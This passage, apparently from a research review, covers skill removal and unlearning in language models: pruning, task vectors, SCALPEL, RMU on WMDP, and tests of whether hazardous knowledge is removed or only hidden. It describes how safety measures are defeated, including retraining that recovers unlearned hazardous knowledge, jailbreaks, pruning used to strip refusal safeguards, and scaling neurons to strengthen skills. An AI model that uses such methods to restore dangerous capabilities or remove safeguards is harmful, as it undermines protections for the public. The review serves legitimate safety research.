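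Li and colleagues got better results by suppressing the unwanted skill rather than removing it, so the skill is still in the weights. Their best method checks whether the model's activations fall in the range typical of that skill and, if so, replaces the answer with a message that the query is invalid. In most tests, it cut the target skill by more than 80% and other abilities by less than 10%.

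A better way of choosing neurons may help. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) looked for neurons specific to one programming language. To find them, they multiplied the size of each neuron's activation by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation would affect the model's prediction errors. They tested the models on real programming problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts passed every test.

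Disabling a selected 0.34% of the neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model reduced the share of Python problems it solved from 46% to 8%. Disabling the same number of neurons at random reduced it only to 38%. An older method that uses only activations cut Python performance by less than a tenth. Selective pruning also uses only activations, though in a different way, so it may miss important neurons.

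The side effects on other programming languages varied widely. Disabling the Python neurons cut JavaScript performance from 41% to 9%, nearly as large a fall as in Python. But disabling 315 neurons specific to Go cut Go performance from 35% to 4% and barely affected Python. In Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, disabling the Python neurons hardly affected JavaScript. So the overlap between two skills depends partly on how a particular model learned them, and a developer would have to measure it again for each new model. Yin and colleagues didn't measure the effect on ordinary prose, so their results don't show whether a model could lose all its coding skill this way and still write well.

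### Is pruning safer to publish?

Pochinkov and Schoots think pruning is hard to misuse because people can't run it in reverse to strengthen a skill, whereas they typically can with fine-tuning methods.

Task arithmetic, from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, is the clearest example of a reversible method. Start with a model whose weights are *θ*<sub>pre</sub>, and fine-tune it on some task to get new weights, *θ*<sub>ft</sub>. The difference is called the task vector:

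*τ* = *θ*<sub>ft</sub> − *θ*<sub>pre</sub>

It records how much the training changed each weight. The edited model is then

*θ*<sub>new</sub> = *θ*<sub>pre</sub> + *λτ*,

where *λ* sets the direction and strength of the edit. If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, its entry in the task vector is 0.06. Setting *λ* to 1 gives 0.56, the fine-tuned model. Setting it to −1 gives 0.44, which moves the weight the same distance the other way and, when every weight moves like this, tends to make the model worse at the task.

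To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic comments | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Task vector added | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Subtraction made the model about six times less likely to produce a toxic comment, with little harm to its general performance. But it required training a model that produced toxic comments more than half the time. Pruning achieved a similar reduction for the same rise in perplexity, without creating a more toxic model first.

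Task vectors may also be useful in models other than the one they came from. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), researchers took task vectors from one image-recognition model and subtracted them from another. This cut accuracy on the target task by 35.2 points, and on two broader tests by 4.5 and 6.7 points. If adding task vectors works across language models in the same way, a published task vector for a dangerous skill could strengthen that skill in many models.

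Still, the reversal gives a malicious user little new capability. Adding the full task vector produces the fine-tuned model, which anyone with suitable data can make without task arithmetic. The greater risk comes from publishing the dangerous dataset or the task vector itself, which saves other people the work of making them. A researcher could describe the method without releasing either.

To remove a skill by pruning, someone first has to find which parts of the model support it. Setting those parts to zero can't strengthen the skill, but knowing which parts they are can help someone who wants to strengthen it. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that were important for maths problems but not for general language. Setting these weights to zero destroyed the models' maths ability and harmed other abilities about as much as random pruning did.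 Multiplying them by between 1.01 and 1.1 instead raised scores by 4% to 17% on a set of grade-school maths problems and by 5% to 35% on a harder set.

These gains are modest compared with what fine-tuning can achieve. Christ and colleagues also report the best of several settings for each model, and enlarging random weights sometimes helped too. Even so, their experiment is some evidence that isolating a skill can help people improve it. Publishing a list of the neurons behind a dangerous skill could therefore help people strengthen that skill as well as remove it.

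The broader claim that pruning is unlikely to make a model more harmful is plausible if harm comes from added skill. Removing neurons won't add to a model's knowledge of chemistry, and Pochinkov and Schoots never increased the weights they found.

But a model can also become more harmful by losing restraint. The paper's toxicity experiments show that pruning can change a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and the paper describes the method as suitable for any task with a representative dataset. The scoring formula does not limit the forget set to harmful behaviour. The claim was reasonable for the models that were pruned, such as OPT and GPT-2, which had no refusal training. Modern chat models do have refusal training, and researchers have since used pruning to remove safeguards.

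## Learning how skills are stored by deleting them

Removing an ability can also show how a model stores it, which was one reason for selective pruning. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain in a similar way, by examining patients with strokes, injuries or tumours. In 1861 the French doctor Paul Broca described a man who could say little except "tan" but seemed to understand other people. After the man died, Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that speech depends on that area.

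### What damage can show

Broca's case is a single dissociation, because damage in one place impaired one ability (speaking) and spared another (understanding). This suggests that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, but speaking may just be harder, in which case moderate damage almost anywhere would impair it first.

In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with the reverse problem. They spoke fluently, though often in nonsense, and understood little of what they heard. Their damage was further back, in the left temporal lobe. Together, the two kinds of patient form a double dissociation, which is evidence against the idea that speech fails first only because it is harder than understanding.

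The same reasoning applies to language models. Li and colleagues could prune away grade-school maths while keeping Python, but not the reverse, so they showed only a single dissociation. A double dissociation would require a second set of neurons whose removal ruins Python but leaves maths intact. Researchers have since asked whether the ability to produce harmful answers can be separated in this way from the ability to recognise them.

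Even a double dissociation shows only that each part is necessary for its skill, not that it is sufficient. Cutting a lamp's cord puts the lamp out, but a cord gives no light by itself. To show sufficiency, a researcher would have to produce the skill with one part alone, for example by moving that part into a model that lacks the skill.

### How SCALPEL removes a skill

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) tried to find a small change to a model's weights that disables one skill and little else. They assumed that each skill draws on many parts of a model and that each part serves several skills. If so, disabling whole neurons or layers would damage other skills too.

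They therefore used low-rank adapters, a common and cheap way to fine-tune a model. The model's weights are arranged in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. An adapter leaves the original matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> unchanged and adds a correction to its output:

*h* = *W*<sub>0</sub>*x* + (*α*/*r*)*BAx*

Here *x* is the input vector and *h* is the output. The small matrix *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers, and *B* turns those numbers into the correction. The adapter's rank is *r*, and *α* sets the size of the correction. Fu and colleagues used a rank of 2, so each adapter can respond to only two patterns in its input. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, *A* and *B* together have 8,000 weights, compared with 4 million in the original matrix.

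Fine-tuning normally makes right answers more likely. SCALPEL instead trains the adapters to reduce the gap between a right answer and a wrong one:

*L*<sub>target</sub> = log *p*(right) − log *p*(wrong)

In the paper's example, the task is to translate "hello" into French. The right answer is "bonjour" and the wrong answer is "adios". If the original model gives "bonjour" a probability of 0.60 and "adios" 0.03, the loss is log(0.60/0.03), or about 3.0. If training changes the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.10, the loss falls to about 1.1. If both are 0.20, the loss is zero because the two answers are equally likely. For tasks that compare whole sentences, Fu and colleagues use the average log-probability per token.

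The formula has two weaknesses. Only the ratio matters, so the loss is also zero if both answers have a probability of 0.001 and the model writes something else. The loss in the published formula can also fall below zero. If "bonjour" fell to 0.05 and "adios" rose to 0.40, the loss would be about −2.1. Training can therefore reward the model for preferring the wrong answer, although the stated aim is to make the two equally likely.

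Three more terms protect the model's other abilities:

*L* = *L*<sub>target</sub> + *λ*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>text</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>norm</sub> + *λ*<sub>3</sub>*L*<sub>sparse</sub>

- *L*<sub>text</sub> is the average squared size of the adapters' corrections on general text. It is lowest when the adapters leave such text alone.
- *L*<sub>norm</sub> is the average squared adapter weight, which keeps the weights from growing too large.
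- *L*<sub>sparse</sub> is the average absolute adapter weight. It pushes many weights towards zero, so that the edit is concentrated in fewer places.

The *λ*s set the strength of each penalty. In a test on translation, dropping any one of the three made the removal slightly less effective and harmed other abilities more.

### How selective the edits were

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. Fu and colleagues built 24 tasks, including arithmetic, translation and moral reasoning, from examples that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and people filtered. They also used 67 grammar tasks from the BLiMP benchmark, which pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one. Accuracy is how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

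On five of the tasks, they compared SCALPEL with eight established methods for finding the parts of a model that matter to a task. One, for example, looks for layers whose average activations differ most between right and wrong predictions. They added noise to the ten parts that each of the eight methods ranked highest, and limited SCALPEL to ten parts too. The table compares SCALPEL with whichever of the eight reduced accuracy most. The general score is the share of questions from all 24 tasks that the model gets right when it writes its own answers. Before any edit, the model had a perplexity of 11.1 and a general score of 0.50.

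| Task | Accuracy points lost: SCALPEL | Accuracy points lost: best other method | Perplexity: SCALPEL vs other | General score: SCALPEL vs other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 | 18 | 11.2 vs 12.3 | 0.49 vs 0.45 |
| Common sense | 21 | 18 | 11.2 vs 27.1 | 0.47 vs 0.18 |
| Working out who received something | 43 | 38 | 11.2 vs 104 | 0.49 vs 0.04 |
| Moral reasoning | 28 | 25 | 11.1 vs 16.6 | 0.50 vs 0.38 |
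| Analogies | 20 | 11 | 11.1 vs 15.3 | 0.48 vs 0.38 |

SCALPEL reduced accuracy more than the other methods on every task, but usually by a small margin. Each task had 200 to 400 examples, with a tenth kept for testing, so a difference of two or three points is about one question. SCALPEL's main advantage was that it did much less damage to other capabilities.

That advantage comes partly from how the comparison was set up. SCALPEL's edit was trained to spare other abilities, while the other methods only selected where to add noise. The results show that a trained edit does less harm than noise, but not that SCALPEL is better at finding where a skill is stored. A fairer comparison would be to train adapters in the places each method selected.

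SCALPEL also worked in five other models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, lowering common sense accuracy by 10 to 38 points. Across all 24 tasks in the Llama model, average accuracy fell from 67.5% to 41.6%, while the general score fell only from 0.497 to 0.472. Results varied a lot between tasks. Spatial reasoning improved slightly, and removing language generation raised perplexity from 11 to 51. Fu and colleagues suggest that abilities like dialogue and language generation share too much of the model with other abilities to isolate easily.

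The general score could also hide serious damage to a single skill. It averages 24 tasks, so a skill that fell from 50% to zero would lower it by only about two percentage points. Because each skill had its own edit, the experiments could have shown many double dissociations, for example that the translation edit spares arithmetic and the arithmetic edit spares translation. The paper reports averages instead of results for such pairs.

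### Losing a skill or losing an answer format

The arithmetic edit looks like the cleanest removal by its scores, but the edited model must still respond to some difference between right and wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero, while perplexity didn't change and the general score rose slightly. A model that couldn't tell the two answers apart should get about 50% accuracy.

In the recipient task, the model completes sentences such as "Diego gave the gift to". Before the edit, the probability of Estelle, the right answer, was 0.31 higher than that of Diego. After the edit, it was 0.22 lower. Fu and colleagues take such reversals as evidence that the model has lost the ability to identify the recipient, but it could equally have kept the ability and learned to choose the other name. Scores in dialogue and summarization also fell to zero, and the score in moral reasoning fell to 19%.

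Some of the tests were also doubtful. The unedited model scored below 50% on six of the 24 tasks, including 12% on one, perhaps because the wrong answers were often more common words. On one moral question, about whether to stand up for justice, it gave "yes" a probability only 0.014 higher than "no", so there was very little preference to remove.

An edit could also disrupt the model's answers in the test format and leave the skill intact. The translation prompts ask for a single word, often in phrases like "The answer is". An adapter might learn to detect such phrases and interfere with the output that follows. Accuracy would fall, but general text would be unaffected because it rarely contains these prompts. The penalty on general text may even encourage this, since an edit that responds only to the test format would keep the penalty low.

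The general score is a partial check, because the model has to write its own answers. It covers about 50 questions from each of the 24 tasks, apparently including the removed one, so a complete loss of arithmetic should have lowered it. But scores on other tasks may have risen by chance and hidden the loss, and the paper gives no breakdown by task. A more direct test would ask the edited model to translate a paragraph, or to solve a word problem that requires the same arithmetic. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which the choice of test mattered. Standard tests suggested that models had forgotten information, but changing the questions and using strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

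### What the edits suggest about layers

Fu and colleagues also used the adapters to map where skills are stored. They measured the size of the product *BA* for each adapter and summed the results by layer. They reasoned that if removing a skill requires a large change to a layer, that layer must encode the skill strongly.

Basic language tasks peaked in the early to middle layers, complex reasoning in the middle to late layers, and creative tasks later still. Among the grammar tasks, those about word forms (such as "hasn't" and "haven't") peaked earliest, and those about meaning were spread throughout the model. The paper's results place sentence structure in the later layers, but its conclusion places it in the middle ones. Fu and colleagues think the overall order fits linguistic theories in which language processing builds from simple forms to complex structures.

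They also found that related skills had similar adapters. For the 24 general tasks, this could reflect similar wording, since many of the moral questions, for example, have yes-or-no answers. The grammar tasks are better evidence, because all 67 involve comparing two sentences and their adapters still clustered by type of grammar.

A rank of 2 was enough to reduce accuracy on all five main tasks, and higher ranks usually reduced it less. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that a skill occupies only a few dimensions of the model's weights. But a rank-8 adapter can make any change that a rank-2 adapter can, so its weaker results must come from how training went. On common sense, ranks 1, 4 and 8 each lowered accuracy by 3 points and rank 2 lowered it by 21, which looks more like an unstable result than a finding about how common sense is stored. A small change can also disable a skill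 that occupies many dimensions, just as cutting the cord disables a whole lamp. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their two-dimensional edits may not be the only or the smallest ones that work.

It would also help to know what the map looks like when there is no skill to find. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots in the brain without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues warn that many methods for interpreting AI can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. One could train SCALPEL's adapters on a task whose "right" answers were chosen at random. If the adapters' layers still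 formed a sensible pattern, such patterns would reveal little about skills.

### Models compensate for damage

Damage to a brain can be hard to interpret because other areas may take over the lost function. Later layers of a language model can also compensate for a disabled layer, even within a single prediction. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's most likely answer.

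In one example, researchers disabled layer 18, and layer 20 began to contribute much more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the score the answer had lost.

A researcher who looks only at the final answer can therefore badly underestimate a layer. The total effect of disabling it is

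total effect = direct effect + compensation

If a layer adds 10 to the score of the right answer and later layers make up 7 when it is disabled, the score falls by only 3. As McGrath and colleagues point out, a small effect therefore doesn't show that the disabled part was unimportant. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes networks to develop backups, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied compensated in this way even though it had been trained without dropout.

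*Repair* may be the wrong word for some of this compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that later parts of a model already oppose an earlier part while the model is intact, so deleting the earlier part merely ends that opposition. McGrath and colleagues' results partly fit this account, because almost all of the compensation after damage to layer 23 came from feed-forward layers that had been lowering the answer's score.

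Opposition between layers also seems common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, a large edit to a layer might block a correction rather than remove a skill.

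The distinction affects what a developer has to remove. If a second part of the model can take over, the developer has to disable that too, but if the rest of the model merely stops opposing the missing part, there may be no second copy to find. Testing parts one at a time can miss a backup, because disabling it has no effect while the main part is working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore disables the main parts first and looks for others that become more important as a result. This method recovered backups that researchers had already documented in one well-studied case, and it also worked on eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

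SCALPEL avoids part of this problem. Its loss depends on the final answer, after any compensation, so training keeps adjusting the adapters until the backups fail too. But this makes the map of layers harder to interpret, because some of the largest changes may be in parts that the intact model doesn't use for the skill.

### Finding a fact and changing it

SCALPEL's map rests on the assumption that the best place to remove a skill is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a similar assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

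They used causal tracing to locate each fact. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92 as the city where the Space Needle is. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Restoring the original activations a few layers at a time shows which layers bring back the right answer, and those layers presumably store the fact.

Hase and colleagues then tried to replace each fact with a false one by editing a single layer, and repeated this at nine layers. The edits did not work best in the layers that tracing had picked out, as they should have if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, because some layers are better to edit whatever the fact. Adding the tracing results for each fact raised that to only 94.8%.

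They also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Location explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Their tentative explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit to one layer can override what the model has accumulated in others.

Hase and colleagues studied short factual statements in fairly small models, and skills may behave differently. Still, they found that an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact. This undermines the usual way of confirming where something is stored, which is to edit the model there and see whether its behaviour changes. In SCALPEL, the layers with the largest adapters are therefore places where changing the weights worked, but the skill may be stored elsewhere.

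### Neurons with one main job

Fu and colleagues edited weights across the whole model partly because they expected single components to serve several unrelated skills. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that neurons are more specialized than that. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main function in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He considers the figures rough because they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

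A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much weaker activations matter by switching off the weakest 92.2% in the expert blocks of a 35-billion-parameter model at each prediction. The model's loss, which measures prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though some had mixed roles. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that describing a computation with neurons takes no more units than describing it with features from a second model trained to untangle the first model's activations.

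Models still need many neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The number may matter more than the share to someone trying to remove a skill, since they would have more neurons to check.

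Clean removal also requires that the neurons behind the unwanted skill are not needed for anything else. Even a neuron with one clear job may not meet this requirement, because many skills can use that job. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds "John" to the model's prediction both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who deleted this neuron to remove knowledge of hacking tools would also interfere with a fact about the Bible. The model might still get both facts right, because each fact usually depends on many neurons.

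Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent related concepts, which makes them useful for checking an edit even if no single neuron is worth deleting. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous material and found that some of the changes worked rather like a backdoor, which affects behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. A similar check on SCALPEL could show whether its translation edit changes neurons for French words or neurons that respond to "The answer is".

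## Unlearning hazardous knowledge, and its recovery

Researchers can't publish everything about an experiment on knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, as they can for code or translation, because a good test of that knowledge would itself contain dangerous facts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses questions about closely related material. It also introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method for making a trained model unlearn that material. The questions became a standard test, and other researchers have since used them to check whether RMU and similar methods remove knowledge or only hide it.

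### What the questions measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions by working through the steps an attacker would have to take, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

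WMDP's questions are proxies because they test for precursors, neighbours or components of more dangerous knowledge. A model should keep general biology, such as what mitochondria do. Instructions for producing smallpox are too dangerous to put in a public test. WMDP tests knowledge between these extremes, such as expert-level virology, on the theory that a model without it couldn't supply most of the worst material either. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

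Li and colleagues tested whether unlearning milder material would lower scores on a private set of especially hazardous biology questions as well as on the public set. It did, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for the more hazardous ones.

A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. It may also have memorised the answers, because many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in its training data. Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative, because a model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. This inference fails if the model knows the answers but doesn't give them.

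### How RMU works

RMU changes the activations inside a model rather than training it to give different answers. Li and colleagues found that if hazardous text produces very large activations in an early layer, later layers have trouble processing them. RMU therefore trains the model to produce such activations on hazardous text and to leave its activations on other text alone. The loss has a part for each aim:

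*L*<sub>f</sub> = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² over tokens *t* in the forget set

*L*<sub>r</sub> = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*)‖² over tokens *t* in the retain set

*L* = *L*<sub>f</sub> + *λL*<sub>r</sub>

Here *h*(*t*) is the model's activation vector for token *t* at one chosen layer, and *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the original model's activation vector for the same token and layer. The vector **u** is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The number *c* sets how far the activations should move in that direction, and *λ* sets how strongly training preserves the original activations on other text.

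Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 50. The target is then (30, 40). If a word in a virology paper produces the activations (1, 2), their squared distance from the target is 29² + 38², or 2,285, and training reduces this by moving the activations towards (30, 40). If a word in an encyclopedia article produced (3, 1) before training and now produces (3, 2), the penalty is 1, and training moves the activations back towards (3, 1). Every word in the hazardous texts has the same target, so the closer the activations get to it, the less information they contain about which word produced them.

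The forget set consisted of the scientific papers on which the WMDP questions were based for biology, and passages from GitHub for cybersecurity. RMU never trained on the questions themselves, so a lower score would mean that the forgetting had spread beyond the exact training examples. The retain set was text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because similar texts could teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

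They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

### The original results

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RMU. MMLU is the general knowledge test.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
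| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These results were striking for 2024. Scores on hazardous knowledge fell close to chance, while scores on general knowledge fell by at most two points. Li and colleagues also tried three older methods on Zephyr. None brought the model's biology score below 43%, and two left it barely able to hold a conversation.

The MMLU average hides damage to subjects close to the target. With an early version of the method, Zephyr's score in college biology hardly changed, but its scores fell from 52% to 23% in introductory virology and from 63% to 50% in computer security. Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove harmless school subjects. When they removed law, accuracy fell from 57% to 28% on law questions, but also from 71% to 37% on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep. A general retain set like Wikipedia does little to protect a subject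 that overlaps with the forget set.

### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answers from the model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated jailbreak on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The jailbreak worked on the original Yi model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

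RMU changes only three layers, so its developers thought it might obscure knowledge more than remove it, and further training on cybersecurity text did restore the cybersecurity score. They had designed the method for companies that keep their weights private, and they left open-weight models to future work.

Recovery through further training is hard to interpret, because the training might have taught the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to rule this out. They had a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of 785 historical events. They then retrained it on 628 of these facts and tested it on the other 157.

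The year the World Health Organization was founded can't be used to work out the year of an unrelated battle. If the model dates the battle correctly after retraining, it can't have learned the answer from the retraining data, so the answer must have survived in the weights. Retraining on some of the 785 facts restores the rest because unlearning had suppressed them all in much the same way.

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the model's original weights and *U*(*θ*) its weights after unlearning. The unlearning has fully removed the answer if

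*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0.

Suppose a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Its weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would be if the true year were 1949. Nobody can calculate how much a large model's weights still depend on the true answer, so accuracy on the untouched facts serves as an estimate.

They applied RMU and two other methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with settings that cost it no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. Besides the historical dates, they used general knowledge questions and a version of WMDP without the questions that overlapped. Their measure of success for the attacker was

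recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

with both accuracies measured on the facts left out of retraining. It was at least 88% for every method on everything the model had learned in pretraining.

This ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because both accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65% and the unlearned one recovered to 57%, the recovery rate would be 88%. But guessing alone gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have regained 32 of the 40 points that reflect knowledge, or 80%.

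Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the historical dates. Retraining also worked on a model that its developers had specifically trained to resist it.

The result was different for facts the model had learned only recently. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays, fine-tuned the model to learn the birthdays, and then had it unlearn them. RMU again hid most of the information, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. Many unlearning experiments use invented facts because researchers can control what the model has seen. These experiments may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for virology that a model learned in pretraining.

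To check the test itself, a model that had never seen the invented birthdays was also retrained on some of them. It scored at most 31% on the rest, so the retraining taught it little about those.

Failing this test is strong evidence that knowledge was only hidden, but passing is weaker evidence that it was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the others. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it doesn't work for skills such as coding.

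In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues similarly concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training, because both mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, they found that it took little effort to restore most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU.

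### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one

An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* suggests that a better unlearning method would not solve this, even if it made a model behave exactly as if it had never seen the material. Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

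When further trained in Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three had behaved alike before this training, so the difference must have come from what was left in the bilingual model's weights. A method that adjusts only a model's outputs can therefore produce exactly the intended outputs and still leave the ability easy to recover.

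This also explains why distillation helps: a fresh model trained on an unlearned model's outputs doesn't inherit the old weights. The result still depends on the model being copied. In the arithmetic experiments, RMU damaged the skills it was supposed to keep and left some of the skill it was supposed to remove, and the model distilled from it resisted relearning less than models distilled after better unlearning.

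Training a large model from random weights is very expensive. A cheaper variant, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them:

*θ*<sub>damaged</sub> = (1 − *α*)*θ*<sub>unlearned</sub> + *αβN*

Here *N* is random noise, *β* sets its size and *α* sets how much of the original weights to replace. With *α* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The damaged model then trains to imitate the undamaged one until it regains its wanted abilities. A higher *α* makes the unlearning more durable, but the repair takes more computing. At its strongest, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

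Those results come from small models that had learned Korean or arithmetic. On WMDP, the researchers used Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and a much milder *α* of 0.25. UNDO made the hazardous knowledge slower to return, but it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance of safety and general ability. The researchers attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A large developer could use far more text, and many already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning first would add little to the cost. These experiments don't show how well that would work in a much larger model.

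### Unlearning methods in 2026

Some newer methods do better on Deeb and Roger's test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) introduces one called MCU, which targets minor components of a model's internal representations. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, retraining still recovered some knowledge after MCU, but markedly less than after earlier methods, and the model stayed useful. This is some of the best evidence so far that developers can remove part of what a finished model knows, rather than just hide it.

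*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) ran a harsher test and got a worse result. It took models treated with several well-known unlearning methods and retrained them on all the WMDP biology questions except those held out for testing. None of the methods prevented relearning. Since WMDP questions can overlap, some of the recovered knowledge may have come from the retraining data, so this experiment is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's that the knowledge was hidden. It is still the more practical test for an open-weight model, because the knowledge is just as useful to an attacker whether it was hidden in the model or learned again.

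Even real removal may not protect an open-weight model for long. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) distinguishes the information in a model's weights from how those weights respond to training. A model could contain nothing about a particular virus but enough general virology to learn about it quickly. It would satisfy Deeb and Roger's definition of removal and still be easy to retrain.

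RMU has worked poorly on newer models. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, applied it to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their score multiplies how much hazardous knowledge a model has lost by how much general ability it has kept, after correcting both for guessing. RMU raised this score from 0.28 to 0.40 for Mistral and from 0.27 to 0.28 for Olmo 3, but left it at 0.29 for Llama 3.1 and 0.30 for Qwen2.5. Their own version of RMU adjusts the direction of the activations but not their size, and learns *λ* during training. It scored higher than RMU on three of the models but zero on Llama 3.1. These scores measure only what the models answer, so even the improvements could come from hiding the knowledge rather than removing it.

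Unlearned models also tend to respond to forbidden questions with gibberish. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to reason about whether a question is on the forbidden subject and, if it is, to refuse and explain why. They add gradient ascent to erase the underlying knowledge. They report better results on WMDP than earlier methods, and more resistance to several kinds of attack. But the model must still recognise the forbidden subject to reason this way, so part of the method is closer to refusal training than to removal.

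Casper and colleagues still list tamper-resistant unlearning as an open problem. They note that nobody has thoroughly compared the types of method, and that training models to withstand tampering covers only a narrow range of attacks. They suggest that starting during pretraining might help.

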